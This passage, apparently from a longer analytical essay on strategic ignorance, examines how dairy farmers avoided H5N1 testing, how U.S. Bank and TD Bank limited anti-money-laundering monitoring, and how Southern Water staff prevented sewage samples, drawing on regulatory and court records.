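South Sudan is an example of testing limited by a lack of means. In July 2020 it stopped recommending tests for all contacts and limited them to people with symptoms or at higher risk, much as the CDC did a month later. But *Impact of Policy and Funding Decisions on COVID-19 Surveillance Operations* records that funding and logistical support for contact tracing fell in the same month. Tests from contact tracing and from alerts about suspected cases dropped from 52.6% of all tests in June to 3.4% in January 2021, when the country resumed recommending tests for every contact.

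In the United States, the CDC relaxed its testing advice when many laboratories had spare capacity, and the adviser who pressed for the change was complaining about quarantines. Tanzania was poor and had few tests, so it would have missed some cases under any president. But a government that believes its test kits are faulty can replace them, or send samples abroad for checking, and keep counting. President Magufuli instead dismissed the head of the laboratory, and the national case count remained unchanged into 2021.

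## Bird flu in American dairy herds: farms that declined testing

Many American dairy farmers chose not to test their herds for bird flu in 2024, even though, unlike South Sudan in 2020, they could easily get tests. In March of that year, laboratories found dairy cows infected with H5N1, a bird flu virus that can wipe out a poultry flock within days. By late April the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) was paying for laboratory tests, and results usually came back within three days, according to USDA's *Federal Order to Assist with Developing a Baseline of Critical Information* (2024). Sampling was also simple, because infected cows shed the virus in their milk. One sample from the bulk tank, where a farm stores its milk for collection, can reveal an outbreak before illness is widespread in the herd (USDA 2025).

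### What a positive test set off

The federal duty to report fell on laboratories and state veterinarians. USDA's *Federal Order Requiring Testing for and Reporting of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024) required them to tell USDA of any positive result for influenza A, the type of flu virus that includes H5N1. In most cases the farmer decided whether to test, and if a farmer with sick cows sent in no sample, the laboratories and veterinarians had nothing to report.

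A positive result could be expensive. Infected cows could not cross state lines until 30 days had passed and they had tested negative, and farmers were supposed to throw away their milk. A farm might be unable to sell milk or cattle for weeks, according to Manitoba Co-operator's *US undercounts bird flu in cattle as farmers shun testing* (2024), a Reuters investigation based on interviews in six states. A Colorado veterinarian told KFF Health News, in *How America Lost Control of the Bird Flu*, that some farmers thought the government might order them to kill sick cows, as it does with poultry.

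The result also drew attention to the workers. USDA asked farms with infected herds to tell the local health department each day how many staff might have been exposed. Michigan officials identified 306 exposed people at 23 affected dairies and obtained worker lists from 20 of the farms, according to *Notes from the Field*, a short report on the state's response. They monitored some workers for more than 50 days. Axios' *U.S. faces mounting criticism over bird flu response* (2024) reports that many dairy workers are undocumented immigrants, or migrants who distrust the government or cannot easily miss work.

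In the first weeks, a farmer got little in return for testing. USDA paid for the laboratory work, but not for the veterinarian's visit, the supplies or the shipping. The result often only confirmed what farmers already believed. Rick Naerebout, head of the Idaho Dairymen's Association, said in NOTUS's *Mistrust Between Farmers and the Government Is Jeopardizing Bird Flu Response* that farmers recognised the disease from its symptoms and managed it without confirmation. H5N1 is milder in cattle than in poultry, and a herd can recover. In terms of the decision rule above, a confirmed outbreak cost the farmer a good deal, and early confirmation avoided little private loss.

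### April 2024: a test before crossing a state line

The first federal order, which took effect on 29 April 2024, required a negative test before a dairy cow moved to another state. USDA at first applied this only to cows producing milk. A farm that kept its cows in the state did not have to test them, so the farmer decided whether they were tested. USDA said at the time that it had no plans to extend compulsory testing to other cattle.

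At the end of May, USDA added a voluntary programme. According to USDA's *HPAI Dairy Herd Status Program*, a farm that joined had its milk tested every week. After three negative weeks, it could send cows to other states without testing each one, as long as it stayed in the programme and the results stayed negative. By August, 24 herds had joined, out of roughly 24,000 farms that sold milk. A year later, the number was 115.

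The reward was of little use to a farm that shipped no cows, and a farm that thought its herd would test positive could not expect to earn it. The programme therefore appealed most to owners who believed their herds were healthy. Bar-Gill and Porat's model predicts a similar pattern among homeowners deciding whether to hire a surveyor.

### Refusals on record, and the reasons

Only a few farmers are on record by name or in detail. Terry Dye, who owns two dairies in Colorado, told Reuters that both had been infected that summer and that he had not notified the state because he wanted to deal with it privately. State officials heard about it anyway and quarantined his animals. "Sometimes it's more convenient to not know," Dye said. But he evidently knew his herds were infected, or was nearly certain, so his case is closer to concealment than to strategic ignorance.

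In Oklahoma, a dairy suspected in April that its herd was infected but did not send stored milk to USDA until July. By the time the test confirmed the outbreak, the herd had recovered. The delay is well documented because the account comes from the state, but the dairy's motive is not.

*USDA orders H5N1 testing of some dairy cows* (Branswell, 2024) reports that a federal official acknowledged "a little bit of reluctance" among producers in April 2024 to let USDA gather information on their farms. In Alberta Farmer Express' *Bird flu sparking COVID memories on U.S. farms*, Michigan's agriculture director, Tim Boring, blamed the reluctance on stigma as well as money. Some farmers distrusted officials or did not believe the virus was serious. Keith Poulsen, who runs Wisconsin's veterinary laboratory, said in WPR's *Fear over avian flu has died down for Wisconsin dairy farms* that farms were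 reluctant partly because federal guidance did not make clear what would happen after a positive test. He added that the industry worried about losing consumers' confidence.

Only some of these reasons amount to strategic ignorance. A farmer who thinks the disease is harmless may see no point in testing even if a positive result carries no penalty, while one who fears a quarantine is avoiding the consequences of knowing. Poulsen described the second attitude when he told Reuters that Wisconsin farmers would probably not test even if they suspected an outbreak, because it was cheaper to let the herd recover.

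State officials mostly explained the farmers' reluctance rather than defending it. They themselves objected to USDA's requirement to test each cow before a journey, because it burdened farms and laboratories. The U.S. Animal Health Association passed a resolution asking USDA to drop the requirement for states that regularly tested their milk supply.

### Compensation for lost milk

By August 2024, the USDA was offering to pay owners of infected herds the cost of veterinary care and 90% of the value of lost milk. This gave farmers a reason to confirm an outbreak, since infected cows would give less milk either way, but owners were paid only if the outbreak was confirmed.

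Suppose an outbreak costs a farm $100,000 in milk. The farm bears the whole loss if it doesn't test, but receives $90,000 if it tests positive, so it gains by testing if the quarantine and other consequences cost less than that. If the outbreak is mild and the lost milk is worth only $10,000, the payment falls to $9,000, but the quarantine may cost just as much. Compensation for milk is therefore most likely to reveal severe outbreaks and leave mild ones hidden.

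Only 47 herds had signed up for USDA's financial assistance by mid-August, when the official count of infected herds was about 190. Some of the 47 were uninfected herds whose owners wanted help with protective measures, so fewer than a quarter of the known infected herds had signed up. Experts told Reuters that the incentives did not cover the losses farmers expected. In July 2026, Utah's state veterinarian said that losses at some dairies had exceeded the aid available for milk and treatment, according to an interview reproduced in *Bovine H5N1 Rebounding in Endemic Form* (Hogvet51, 2026), a newsletter by a livestock veterinarian.

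Other proposals would have reduced the harm a positive result could do to a farm. Veterinarians asked USDA early on to offer confidentiality as well as money to farms that agreed to test. Axios' *Health officials pitch anonymous bird flu testing* (2024) reports that Ashish Jha, a former White House Covid-19 coordinator, and a few other public health experts proposed anonymous testing in July 2024. Anonymous results could show how far the virus had spread, but if nobody could trace a result to a farm, officials could not quarantine the herd or check on its workers.

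### Colorado takes the decision away from farmers

Colorado was the first state to make regular testing compulsory. The Colorado Department of Agriculture's *Order of the Commissioner of Agriculture* (2024) required every licensed dairy cow farm to submit a bulk-tank sample each week from 22 July 2024. Farms already in quarantine were exempt until their release. According to Hoard's Dairyman's *Testing for HPAI now required in Colorado*, a state-certified sampler had to collect the milk. Farmers therefore could not choose whether to test or which milk to send. Any result other than a clear negative led to quarantine.

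By then the virus had reached nearly half of the state's licensed dairies. In High Plains Journal's *Colorado commercial dairy operations to test for HPAI under surveillance mandate*, Maggie Baldwin, the state veterinarian, said that nearly three months of work had not curbed the spread and that the dairy and poultry industries strongly supported the order. The poultry industry had an interest in it because an outbreak on a dairy could spread to a neighbouring egg farm.

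The first results added nine herds, bringing the state's total to 63, according to CIDRAP's *Colorado's bulk-tank testing IDs more avian flu in dairy herds*. The earlier system had missed these infections, but that does not mean the owners had avoided testing. Officials did not say whether the cows had shown symptoms, and owners whose cows looked healthy may not have suspected anything.

The same figures suggest that most of the outbreaks then active in Colorado were already known. If dozens of farms had been hiding active infections in late July, the first tests should have found more than nine. But a milk test detects the virus itself, so it would have missed any herd that had already recovered.

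### December 2024: the National Milk Testing Strategy

On 6 December 2024 USDA extended compulsory sampling to the whole country. Its *Federal Order Requiring Additional Testing* (2024) obliges dairy farms, milk hauliers, transfer stations and processing plants to allow sampling of raw milk whenever USDA requests it. USDA now decides whether to sample the milk, usually with state officials.

Under the National Milk Testing Strategy, which began the same month, officials first test milk from silos at processing plants. Each silo holds milk from many farms, so officials can look for the virus across a whole region without asking each farmer. If a silo tests positive, the state investigates and samples individual herds to find the source. Farms linked to an infected herd must also allow testing, according to USDA.

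USDA needed the states to organise the sampling, and they joined at different speeds. WLJ's *USDA adds states to milk testing program* (2025) reports that 36 states had enrolled by early 2025, covering two-thirds of dairy herds and nearly 75% of milk production. Texas, Wisconsin and Idaho had not yet joined, according to Musto's *Six more states join national milk testing strategy*. In its *Letter of appreciation for USDA's continued partnership*, NASDA, the association of state agriculture departments, later put enrolment at 46 of the 48 contiguous states.

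In April 2026 USDA gave states more reason to test regularly by dropping the requirement to test individual milk-producing cows before they travel from a state with "unaffected" status. To keep that status, a state must sample its milk every month. North Carolina had tested all its main dairies in February 2025 but was not sampling regularly. NC State Extension's *USDA National Milk Testing Strategy and Federal Order* explains that the state then planned a silo sampling programme so that its farmers would qualify for the exemption.

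Under these rules, a state cannot gain by leaving milk untested. *OK People Move Along Nothing to See Here*, by Hogvet51, quotes a *Science* article reporting that in spring 2026 Texas had not found an infected herd for almost a year, but USDA still classed the state as affected because not every silo had been sampled. Texas then gained unaffected status.

USDA (2026) says that milk testing found the first infected herds in Arizona, Nebraska, Nevada and Wisconsin, and that tests before interstate travel would have missed the infections in three of those states. USDA was defending its new policy when it said this, but the discoveries are documented. The Arizona herd had no symptoms, so its owner had no obvious reason to test.

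Wisconsin provides a check on the suspicion that farmers were hiding outbreaks. The state joined the testing program in May 2025 and went on to sample nearly all its licensed dairies every month. The first infected herd turned up that December, and genetic sequencing showed that the virus had recently passed from wild animals to cattle, according to a USDA statement reproduced in Hogvet51's *Peace on Earth in Solstice Darkness as Wisconsin Dairy Case is Sequenced*. Wisconsin's earlier count of zero may therefore have been correct, although an outbreak could have come and gone before the sampling began.

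### How many infections went unseen?

The earliest sign of missed infections came in April 2024, when the Food and Drug Administration found remnants of the virus in milk on sale, as AVMA's *USDA requires HPAI testing for lactating dairy cattle before movement* reports. A later federal study of roughly 300 retail dairy samples found no live virus, which suggests that pasteurisation had killed it. Farmers were supposed to discard milk from infected cows, so the remnants meant that some of it was still reaching processors. Branswell gives two possible explanations: some farmers ignored the advice, or cows without symptoms were shedding the virus. Only the first would put farmers at fault. The remnants also cannot show how many farms were infected, because processors mix milk from different herds.

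Blood tests revealed missed infections in people. Between June and August 2024, health officials interviewed 115 dairy workers in Michigan and Colorado and tested them for antibodies to H5 viruses. Eight (7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 13.1%) had signs of recent infection, according to *Serologic Evidence of Recent Infection with Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5) Virus*. All eight had milked cows or cleaned the milking parlour, and four remembered being ill around the time the cows were. The researchers recruited workers who were easy to reach, so the rate may not hold for dairy workers in general.

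Another report titled *Notes from the Field* describes a CDC survey from September 2024, which tested 150 cattle veterinarians recruited through a professional conference. Three of them (2%, confidence interval 0.7% to 5.7%) had antibodies to the virus. The country had then recorded only four human cases linked to dairy cattle, so finding three more among 150 veterinarians suggests that the official count was far too low. But antibodies do not show which animal a person caught the virus from, so both surveys are stronger evidence of missed human infections than of undetected infected herds.

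Estimates of the number of unreported herds rest on conversations with farmers. Joe Armstrong, a veterinarian at the University of Minnesota, thought the true figure for his state was three to five times the official count of nine. Phil Durst of Michigan State University put the shortfall in Michigan at a third or more. Naerebout said that the vast majority of cases nationwide went unreported. All three were in regular contact with farmers, but none based their estimate on a random sample of herds.

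### Herds and workers in late 2026

| Date | Infected herds found since March 2024 | States |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | 33 | 8 |
| Mid-August 2024 | About 190 | 13 |
| Around New Year 2025 | 912 | 16 |
| February 2025 | More than 970 | 17 |
| Late November 2026 | More than 1,200 | 22 |

The first two figures come from USDA's April order and the Reuters investigation, and the February figure comes from Musto. The New Year figure is from CIDRAP's *More avian flu confirmed in US dairy cattle and poultry flocks*, and the latest is from WOWO's *State agriculture officials urge USDA to speed up bird flu vaccine plan*. As with Covid-19, the count depends on both how far the virus has spread and how much testing is done. Much of the rise in late 2024 came from California, which had 697 of the 912 herds after an outbreak that began in August, months before the national strategy.

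At least 146 of the detections date from 2026. Idaho had the most, with 66 by late November (Hogvet51, 2026, *Current U.S. H5N1 Dairy Outbreak Review*). Routine milk testing found Indiana's first two infected herds, which USDA announced on 2 November (Farm and Dairy, *USDA confirms H5N1 bird flu in Indiana dairy herd*). Routine state testing also found Oregon's first (Maldonado, 2026, *Oregon becomes 22nd state to detect bird flu in dairy cattle*).

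Washington had run more than 7,000 tests over two years, all negative, before it confirmed infections on two farms on 8 October, according to a state announcement in Avian Flu Diary's *WSDA* (2026). USDA said the herds had shown symptoms before detection and the virus had probably arrived with cattle from Idaho. Within a month the state had found 43 infected herds. Testing had supported Washington's earlier record of no detected cases, but the virus still spread quickly once it arrived.

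Three dairy workers in Washington caught the virus, and one died on 1 November. By late that month the country had recorded 75 human infections since 2024, including three deaths, according to Anews' *4 recent H5 bird flu cases in US, CDC says* (2026). The Rio Times' *US Bird Flu Death Linked to Dairy Cows* (2026) reports that health officials found 68 of the 75 by monitoring people who had been in contact with animals. This monitoring depends on knowing which herds are infected, so workers are less likely to be tested if the farmer does not test the cows.

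Workers have their own reasons to avoid a test. *Union warns bird flu cases undercounted in Washington* (Whiteside, 2026) reports that the United Farm Workers union said in November 2026 that it had found more sick workers in the state who had not been tested. Some with mild symptoms did not want to miss work, and others feared that displeasing their employers could lead to trouble with immigration officers. The union asked for paid sick leave so that workers could afford to be tested and treated.

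## U.S. Bank: ending the tests that showed unreported suspicious transactions

Until Colorado and the USDA made testing compulsory, most dairy farmers could lawfully leave a sick herd untested. American banks have less freedom, because the law requires them to look for signs of money laundering as well as report them. But a bank largely decides how closely to look. Between 2009 and 2014 U.S. Bank, the country's fifth largest, limited how many warnings its staff would examine. In 2012 it ended the internal tests that showed it was failing to report suspicious transactions.

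### The duties to report and to monitor

Both duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), filed against U.S. Bank on behalf of the Treasury, sets out the rules that applied at the time. A bank had to report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money came from crime, that the customer was trying to evade the Act, or that the transaction had no apparent lawful purpose. Banks sent these suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency that gives police and prosecutors access to them.

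"Reason to suspect" is a form of constructive knowledge, so a bank could break the rule without suspecting anything. But the deadline for a report was normally 30 days after the bank first detected the incident, so a bank that detected nothing had no deadline. An outsider would have to go back through the bank's records to show what it should have suspected.

The Act also required every bank to run a programme against money laundering, with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent audits. The examiners' manual required the programme to be "commensurate" with the bank's risks, so a large bank with many foreign transfers had to do more than a small rural one. The manual did not set the number of transactions a bank had to review or the number of investigators it had to employ.

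### From alert to report

A large bank handles too many transactions for people to read them all, so software picks out the unusual ones. From 2004, U.S. Bank used a commercial program called SearchSpace. One part of it, Security Blanket, scored each transaction monthly by how unexpected it was for that customer and issued alerts on the accounts or customers with the highest totals. The other part, Queries, was a set of 22 rules that checked transactions for known signs of suspicious activity. An investigator then reviewed the account behind each alert and decided whether the bank should file a report.

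The bank had to decide how many alerts the software would issue. With a threshold score of 80, the number of alerts would double if 700 accounts scored above 80 one month and 1,400 did the next. With a cap of 500 alerts a month, the investigators' workload would stay constant however much suspicious activity there was. They would review the 500 highest-scoring accounts each month, and the other 900 in the second month would get no review even though each scored above 80.

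### Alerts capped to fit the staff

Much of what is known about U.S. Bank's caps comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Bancorp* (2018), an agreement in which the bank's parent company accepted a detailed statement of facts as true. The agreement is therefore stronger evidence than an ordinary complaint.

The bank first capped Security Blanket on the advice of the software's vendor. Although the bank was growing, it cut the cap from 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009. In internal memoranda, the bank usually justified the cuts by saying that investigators should concentrate on Queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. But it also capped the six Queries that produced the most alerts. In June 2013 its software flagged more than 57,000 customers for wire transfers, though some may have been counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

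The bank had 32 investigators in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. Competitors were hiring them away because the bank paid less than the market rate. As early as 2005, the bank acknowledged in a document that the limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels".

A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the Security Blanket cap. In February 2013, staff replaced it with score thresholds chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total then ranged from 380 to 610, so investigators were seeing about as many alerts as before.

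### Tests just outside the caps

From at least 2007 the bank tested whether some of its caps were causing it to miss suspicious transactions. In "below-threshold testing", investigators reviewed a sample of alerts that had fallen just outside a cap, as if they had fallen inside it. The cap was probably doing little harm if few of these alerts led to reports, but the bank needed to review more alerts if many did.

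In December 2009 the officer then in charge of the programme told the chief compliance officer that 17 of 47 tested items had led to a report. His memo put the rate at 26%, though 17 of 47 is 36%. He warned that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the bank should be reviewing more alerts, and asked for a meeting about staffing. He got no answer and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two more investigators.

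In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests reported that rates for the four Queries tested had averaged between 30% and 80% over the past year. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* summarises the results as more than 25% and as much as 80% of tested transactions.

These rates come from samples just below the cut-off, where the software had found activity almost as suspicious as the activity above it. They would probably be lower further down the list, so they cannot be applied to all the alerts the bank ignored. But if even a third of the alerts just below the cut-off deserve a report, the bank has stopped reviewing much too soon.

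Members of the committee that set the limits wanted to review more alerts but did not have enough investigators. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. The reason given in the minutes was that most of the customers the tests found would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed anyway. The bank later admitted that this was a pretext. The analysis behind it used a small sample in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed the threshold, and it did not account for the delay in reviewing those who did.

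### What the bank told its regulator

U.S. Bank's main regulator was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another part of the Treasury. Its examiner had repeatedly warned bank officials against basing the amount of monitoring on the size of the staff. The employee who wrote the April 2012 minutes left out the real reason for ending the tests, partly because the OCC could ask to see the minutes. He also wanted to protect himself and his supervisor.

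During reviews in 2008 and 2010, the bank gave the OCC documents showing monthly alert targets and test results. But officials did not disclose that staffing determined the caps, even when the OCC asked how the bank managed its alerts. The chief compliance officer, who kept control of the programme after a promotion in 2010, discouraged newly hired officials from telling the OCC, saying that it already knew. In 2013 he also removed references to the caps from a draft presentation for the bank's chief executive.

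In early 2014, the OCC assigned a new examiner who had previously worked at the bank. The examiner found evidence of the caps and began asking about them. After several months of incomplete answers, the OCC took its concerns to the bank's newly appointed chief risk officer, who brought in outside lawyers. The OCC's discovery of the caps therefore depended partly on luck, since an examiner who had not worked at the bank might have taken longer to find them.

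### Going back through the transactions

A bank's records survive, so suspicious transactions it missed can still be found later, whereas a cow that has recovered no longer has the virus in its milk. Under a 2015 order from the OCC, U.S. Bank re-examined old transactions with the improved monitoring it should have had at the time. This produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering about $719 million in transactions. The breakdown below comes from FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018).

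| What the bank re-examined | Late reports | Value of transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Alert caps, periods between July 2012 and June 2014 | 987 | Over $220 million |
| Queries, September 2015 to February 2016 | 541 | Over $90 million |
| Western Union transfers at its branches, January to June 2014 | 431 | Over $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash services, May 2014 to April 2015 | 162 | Over $380 million |

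The Western Union reports reflect a more basic failure. The bank let people without accounts send money from its branches, although it knew its software would not check those transfers. Until June 2013, nobody investigated the forms that branch staff filled in about suspected laundering.

The re-examination produced about 9 reports for every 100 alerts, a far lower rate than in the earlier tests. The figures are compatible because the re-examination covered many kinds of activity and was not limited to alerts that had narrowly missed a cap. The true number of missing reports is unknown, because the bank re-examined only six-month periods and the caps had lasted for at least five years. One consultant estimated that the bank would have filed another 561 reports if it had kept the Security Blanket limit at 1,000 instead of 500 between April 2006 and December 2008.

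### The price of not looking

In February 2018 the bank and its parent agreed to pay a total of $613 million (Orrick, *Former Bank Executive Assessed $450,000 Penalty*, 2020). Of this, $453 million went to federal prosecutors, $75 million to the OCC, $70 million to FinCEN and $15 million to the Federal Reserve. Prosecutors filed two criminal charges but agreed to drop them after two years if the company kept to the agreement.

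Besides the caps, the penalty covered a charge concerning Scott Tucker, a customer who ran an illegal lending business. In 2011 an investigator at the bank told supervisors that Tucker hid behind shell companies. The bank closed some of his accounts but filed no report until prosecutors sent it a subpoena in November 2013. Because the bank already suspected Tucker, its failure to report him was much closer to concealment than to strategic ignorance.

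A rough calculation shows how the caps could have seemed worthwhile. By 2018 the bank employed 228 people whose work included investigating alerts, 196 more than in 2012. Assuming each cost $100,000 a year, the bank would have saved about $98 million over five years by not employing those 196 extra people. With a penalty of $613 million, that saving exceeds the expected penalty if the chance of being caught is below 16%. The comparison leaves out the damage to the bank's reputation and the more than $200 million it spent improving the programme.

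In 2020 FinCEN imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, for failing to prevent the violations. According to FinCEN, two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate, and he had received memos describing the staff as "stretched dangerously thin". His penalty was less than a thousandth of the bank's, but a sum that size could still matter to a manager deciding whether to ask for a larger budget.

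### Underfunding or strategic ignorance?

The caps look like underfunding. To review more alerts, the bank would have had to hire more investigators, and it did not want to pay for them. The court papers contain little to suggest that it feared the reports themselves, and it would probably have used more investigators if they had cost nothing. The bank could have afforded them, unlike South Sudan, which ran short of money for contact tracing.

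Ending the tests is harder to explain as a saving, because a sample of 47 items took little work compared with the thousands of alerts the bank reviewed each year. But once it had the results, the bank had to either hire investigators or add to the evidence that it was breaking the law. Under the decision rule above, this is the pattern of strategic ignorance, because most of the burden came from knowing the results and little of it from running the tests. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped because the tests showed it was "failing to address an ongoing problem".

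A defender of the decision could reply that measuring a gap is pointless if nobody will pay to close it. The bank's admission partly supports this, because it links the end of the tests to the lack of resources as well as to the high rates. But staff with such an ordinary reason could have written it in the minutes instead of inventing another.

After five years of bad test results, the bank knew in general that it was missing reports, so it is also fair to object that it was hardly ignorant. But it did not know which customers the missing reports concerned, and the duty to report applies to particular transactions. Each round of testing had identified some of these cases, which the bank then reported. Without the tests, such customers could go on moving money without a report.

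The bank's motive makes no difference to the police, who receive no report either way, and it made little difference to the civil penalty. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a civil violation counts as willful if the bank acted with reckless disregard or willful blindness, so the authorities did not have to meet the stricter *Global-Tech* test, which excludes recklessness. FinCEN had also warned banks that it considered caps based on staff numbers reckless. FinCEN's *Civil Money Penalty Assessed Against Wachovia Bank* (2010) records a $110 million penalty in a case that Orrick describes as involving similar conduct. U.S. Bank kept its caps for years after that penalty.

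### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

On 10 October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to break the Bank Secrecy Act and to launder money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* reports that 92% of the bank's transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. The bank had excluded all domestic electronic transfers through the automated clearing house, most cheques and many other types of transaction from its monitoring software.

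U.S. Bank's software scored transactions and then discarded most of the resulting alerts, whereas at TD Bank most transactions never reached the software. A test like U.S. Bank's, which sampled alerts just below a cap, could not have revealed this gap because the unmonitored transactions produced no alerts. But a missing category of transactions is easy to spot in a description of the system. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD Bank admitted, regulators, consultants and the bank's auditors repeatedly raised problems with its monitoring.

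TD Bank executives had set a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets, including the anti-money-laundering budget, were not supposed to rise from year to year. The bank added no new monitoring scenarios from 2014 to 2022 despite rapid growth. This looks more like underfunding than strategic ignorance, since the bank cut back on monitoring to save money and there is no equivalent of the tests U.S. Bank cancelled. Yet the executives knew about the deficiencies for years, and at some point refusing to pay for monitoring becomes a decision not to find out about suspicious transactions.

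Most of the $18.3 trillion that TD Bank did not check may well have been legitimate. FinCEN found that the bank had failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. The Justice Department traced more than $670 million to three laundering networks, one of which had help from five bank employees. Better software would not necessarily have stopped employees who were working for the launderers. The bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties under its plea agreement with the Justice Department, and FinCEN assessed a separate penalty of $1.3 billion.

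### How much monitoring is enough?

Every monitoring system needs a cut-off, and the cost of each additional report rises as a bank works down its list of alerts. If reviewing an alert costs $200, for example, each report costs $400 when half of the alerts lead to reports and $10,000 when only 2% do. A standard of "commensurate" monitoring does not specify the point at which a bank may stop. The harm from laundering falls mostly on other people, so a bank that considers only its own costs will tend to stop early.

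The OCC needs evidence from below the cut-off to judge whether a bank has stopped looking too early, and at U.S. Bank this evidence came from tests that the bank could cancel. Independent checks of the software could have provided this evidence instead. The OCC recommended one from 2008 onwards, but the bank had an employee sign off the work of the colleague who ran the system. That colleague noted that outside auditors would cost at least "tens of thousands" and told the employee, "Until we are forced to go there . . . you are sufficient."

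In its civil case, the Treasury asked the court to make U.S. Bank meet FinCEN once a year for two years, justify its staffing and identify the independent tests it had carried out. A general rule could go further by requiring every bank to sample alerts below its cut-off, give the regulator the results and review more alerts whenever too many of the samples lead to reports. Banks might respond by filing reports on harmless transactions, but they could no longer choose to stop testing for suspicious transactions they had missed.

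## Southern Water and American air monitors: when a missing sample counts as a pass

Between 2010 and 2017, staff at Southern Water, a water and sewage company in south-east England, stopped the flow of treated sewage before some expected sampling visits so that there would be nothing to test. Under the rules of the time, if a sampler found no flow, the visit counted as a pass. In the United States, researchers have found gaps in air-pollution records that suggest some public agencies switched off monitors when they expected dirty air.

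### How sewage works are tested

The Environment Agency, England's environmental regulator, issues a permit for each sewage works. About 300 of Southern Water's 365 works had permits with numerical limits, including limits on the quality of the treated water they released. The Agency sampled this water itself until 2009, when companies took over under operator self-monitoring. According to Ofwat (2019), which regulates water companies' prices, companies had to test the samples, report the results at least quarterly and notify the Agency of any breach as soon as reasonably practicable.

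Sometimes a sampler arrives and finds no water to collect. A small works may release nothing outside the morning and evening peaks, and maintenance can interrupt the flow. Under the Agency's guidance, a sample missed for this reason was assumed to be a pass, and the company did not have to try again. Companies also took samples under a separate European programme, which did require them to reschedule.

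Suppose a works may fail two samples a year and has already failed two by October. If it fails another in November, it fails for the year, but if the sampler finds no flow, it passes. Staff therefore have the most to gain from preventing a sample when they most expect it to fail.

Failed works could also cost Southern Water money, because a company that misses the performance targets Ofwat sets for each five-year period can lose revenue. A failed sample could therefore count against Southern Water with both regulators.

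### Artificial no-flow events

Since 2010, the Agency's guidance had told companies to keep sampling dates secret from the staff who ran the works, but at Southern Water those staff could easily predict them. The company coordinated its two sampling programmes, so a sample taken under European urban waste water rules gave 24 hours' notice of a self-monitoring one. "Osm always taken after urban," an employee wrote in a 2015 email, "osm" meaning operator self-monitoring. Staff also circulated lists of when the next samples were due.

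They could stop the flow by taking wastewater to another works by tanker, pumping treated water round the site again, turning off pumping stations or diverting the flow into storm tanks. Storm tanks spill largely untreated sewage into rivers or the sea once they are full, so diverting the flow to avoid a sample could itself cause pollution.

On 18 February 2013 a report on the works at Warnham noted that tankers were stopping any flow from leaving the site and would continue "until a sample is taken". Southern Water recorded a no-flow event there eight days later. Ofwat concluded that a sample would probably have failed and that, given its earlier results, the works would then have failed too.

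Preventing a sample is strategic ignorance, because nobody learns what the sample would have shown. But Southern Water also gave the Agency false reasons for the missing flow, which is concealment. The staff's conduct was much more active than that of Janis, the landlord who never drove past his rented house, and closer to Judge Posner's example of a man who changes his route to avoid seeing something.

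### How Ofwat established what had happened

The Environment Agency was already investigating Southern Water's data when it alerted Ofwat in December 2016. In June 2017 Ofwat used its legal powers to demand documents. While collecting them that November, the company found emails that pointed to interference with sampling, and it hired outside lawyers to investigate. The lawyers searched about three million emails and attachments for phrases such as "no flow" and "next sample", and the search returned more than 100,000 documents to review. The company told Ofwat about the investigation in March 2018.

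Southern Water then reviewed all 584 no-flow events recorded from 2010 to 2017, comparing each with sensor readings, tanker records and sampling data from the days around it. It gave 99 events a high probability of having been artificial, a rating that required either several pieces of strong evidence or one explicit statement that staff had stopped the flow. It gave another 71 a medium probability. Outside consultants checked the method.

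The other 414 events were not necessarily genuine. The company put an event in its lowest category if it found a good explanation, but also if it found little or no evidence of interference. A manager who arranged a no-flow event by telephone might have left no evidence.

Ofwat's figures show that the suspect events changed the results considerably, even though there were only 170 in eight years at a company with about 300 works to sample.

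| Year | Failed works, as first reported | Counting high-probability events | Counting medium-probability events too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 5 of 298 | 11 | 12 |
| 2014–15 | 3 of 295 | 5 | 6 |
| 2015–16 | 2 of 293 | 6 | 6 |
| 2016–17 | 2 of 293 | 2 | 3 |
| 2017–18 | 2 of 309 | 3 | 4 |

Southern Water had called its 2015–16 compliance the best in its history. Ofwat found that senior managers in the wastewater division took part in hiding the true results, but that board members may not have known. Emails showed that some employees were uncomfortable, but none used the whistleblowing procedure. The first page of the whistleblowing policy warned in bold type that anyone whose disclosure proved malicious or misleading could face disciplinary action.

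### The £126 million package

Ofwat calculated that the false results had saved Southern Water £75 million in performance penalties, and in October 2019 it announced a package worth about £126 million.

| Part of the package | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rebates to customers for the penalties avoided, adjusted for the delay | £91.2 million |
| Further rebates in place of a larger fine | £31.7 million |
| Fine paid to the Treasury | £3 million |

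Most of the package, £91.2 million, was money the company would have owed anyway. This is *R* in the decision rule above, and *F*, the extra penalty, was £34.7 million. On these figures alone, avoiding the samples would have paid off if the chance of discovery was below about 72%. The calculation leaves out legal costs, lost reputation and any criminal penalty.

### Criminal charges

In July 2026 the Environment Agency announced in *EA commences criminal proceedings against Southern Water* that it was prosecuting the company and seven people. Four former employees, including the former chief executive Matthew Wright, are charged with conspiring to defraud the two regulators between 2012 and 2017. The company and the other three people are charged with breaching environmental permits.

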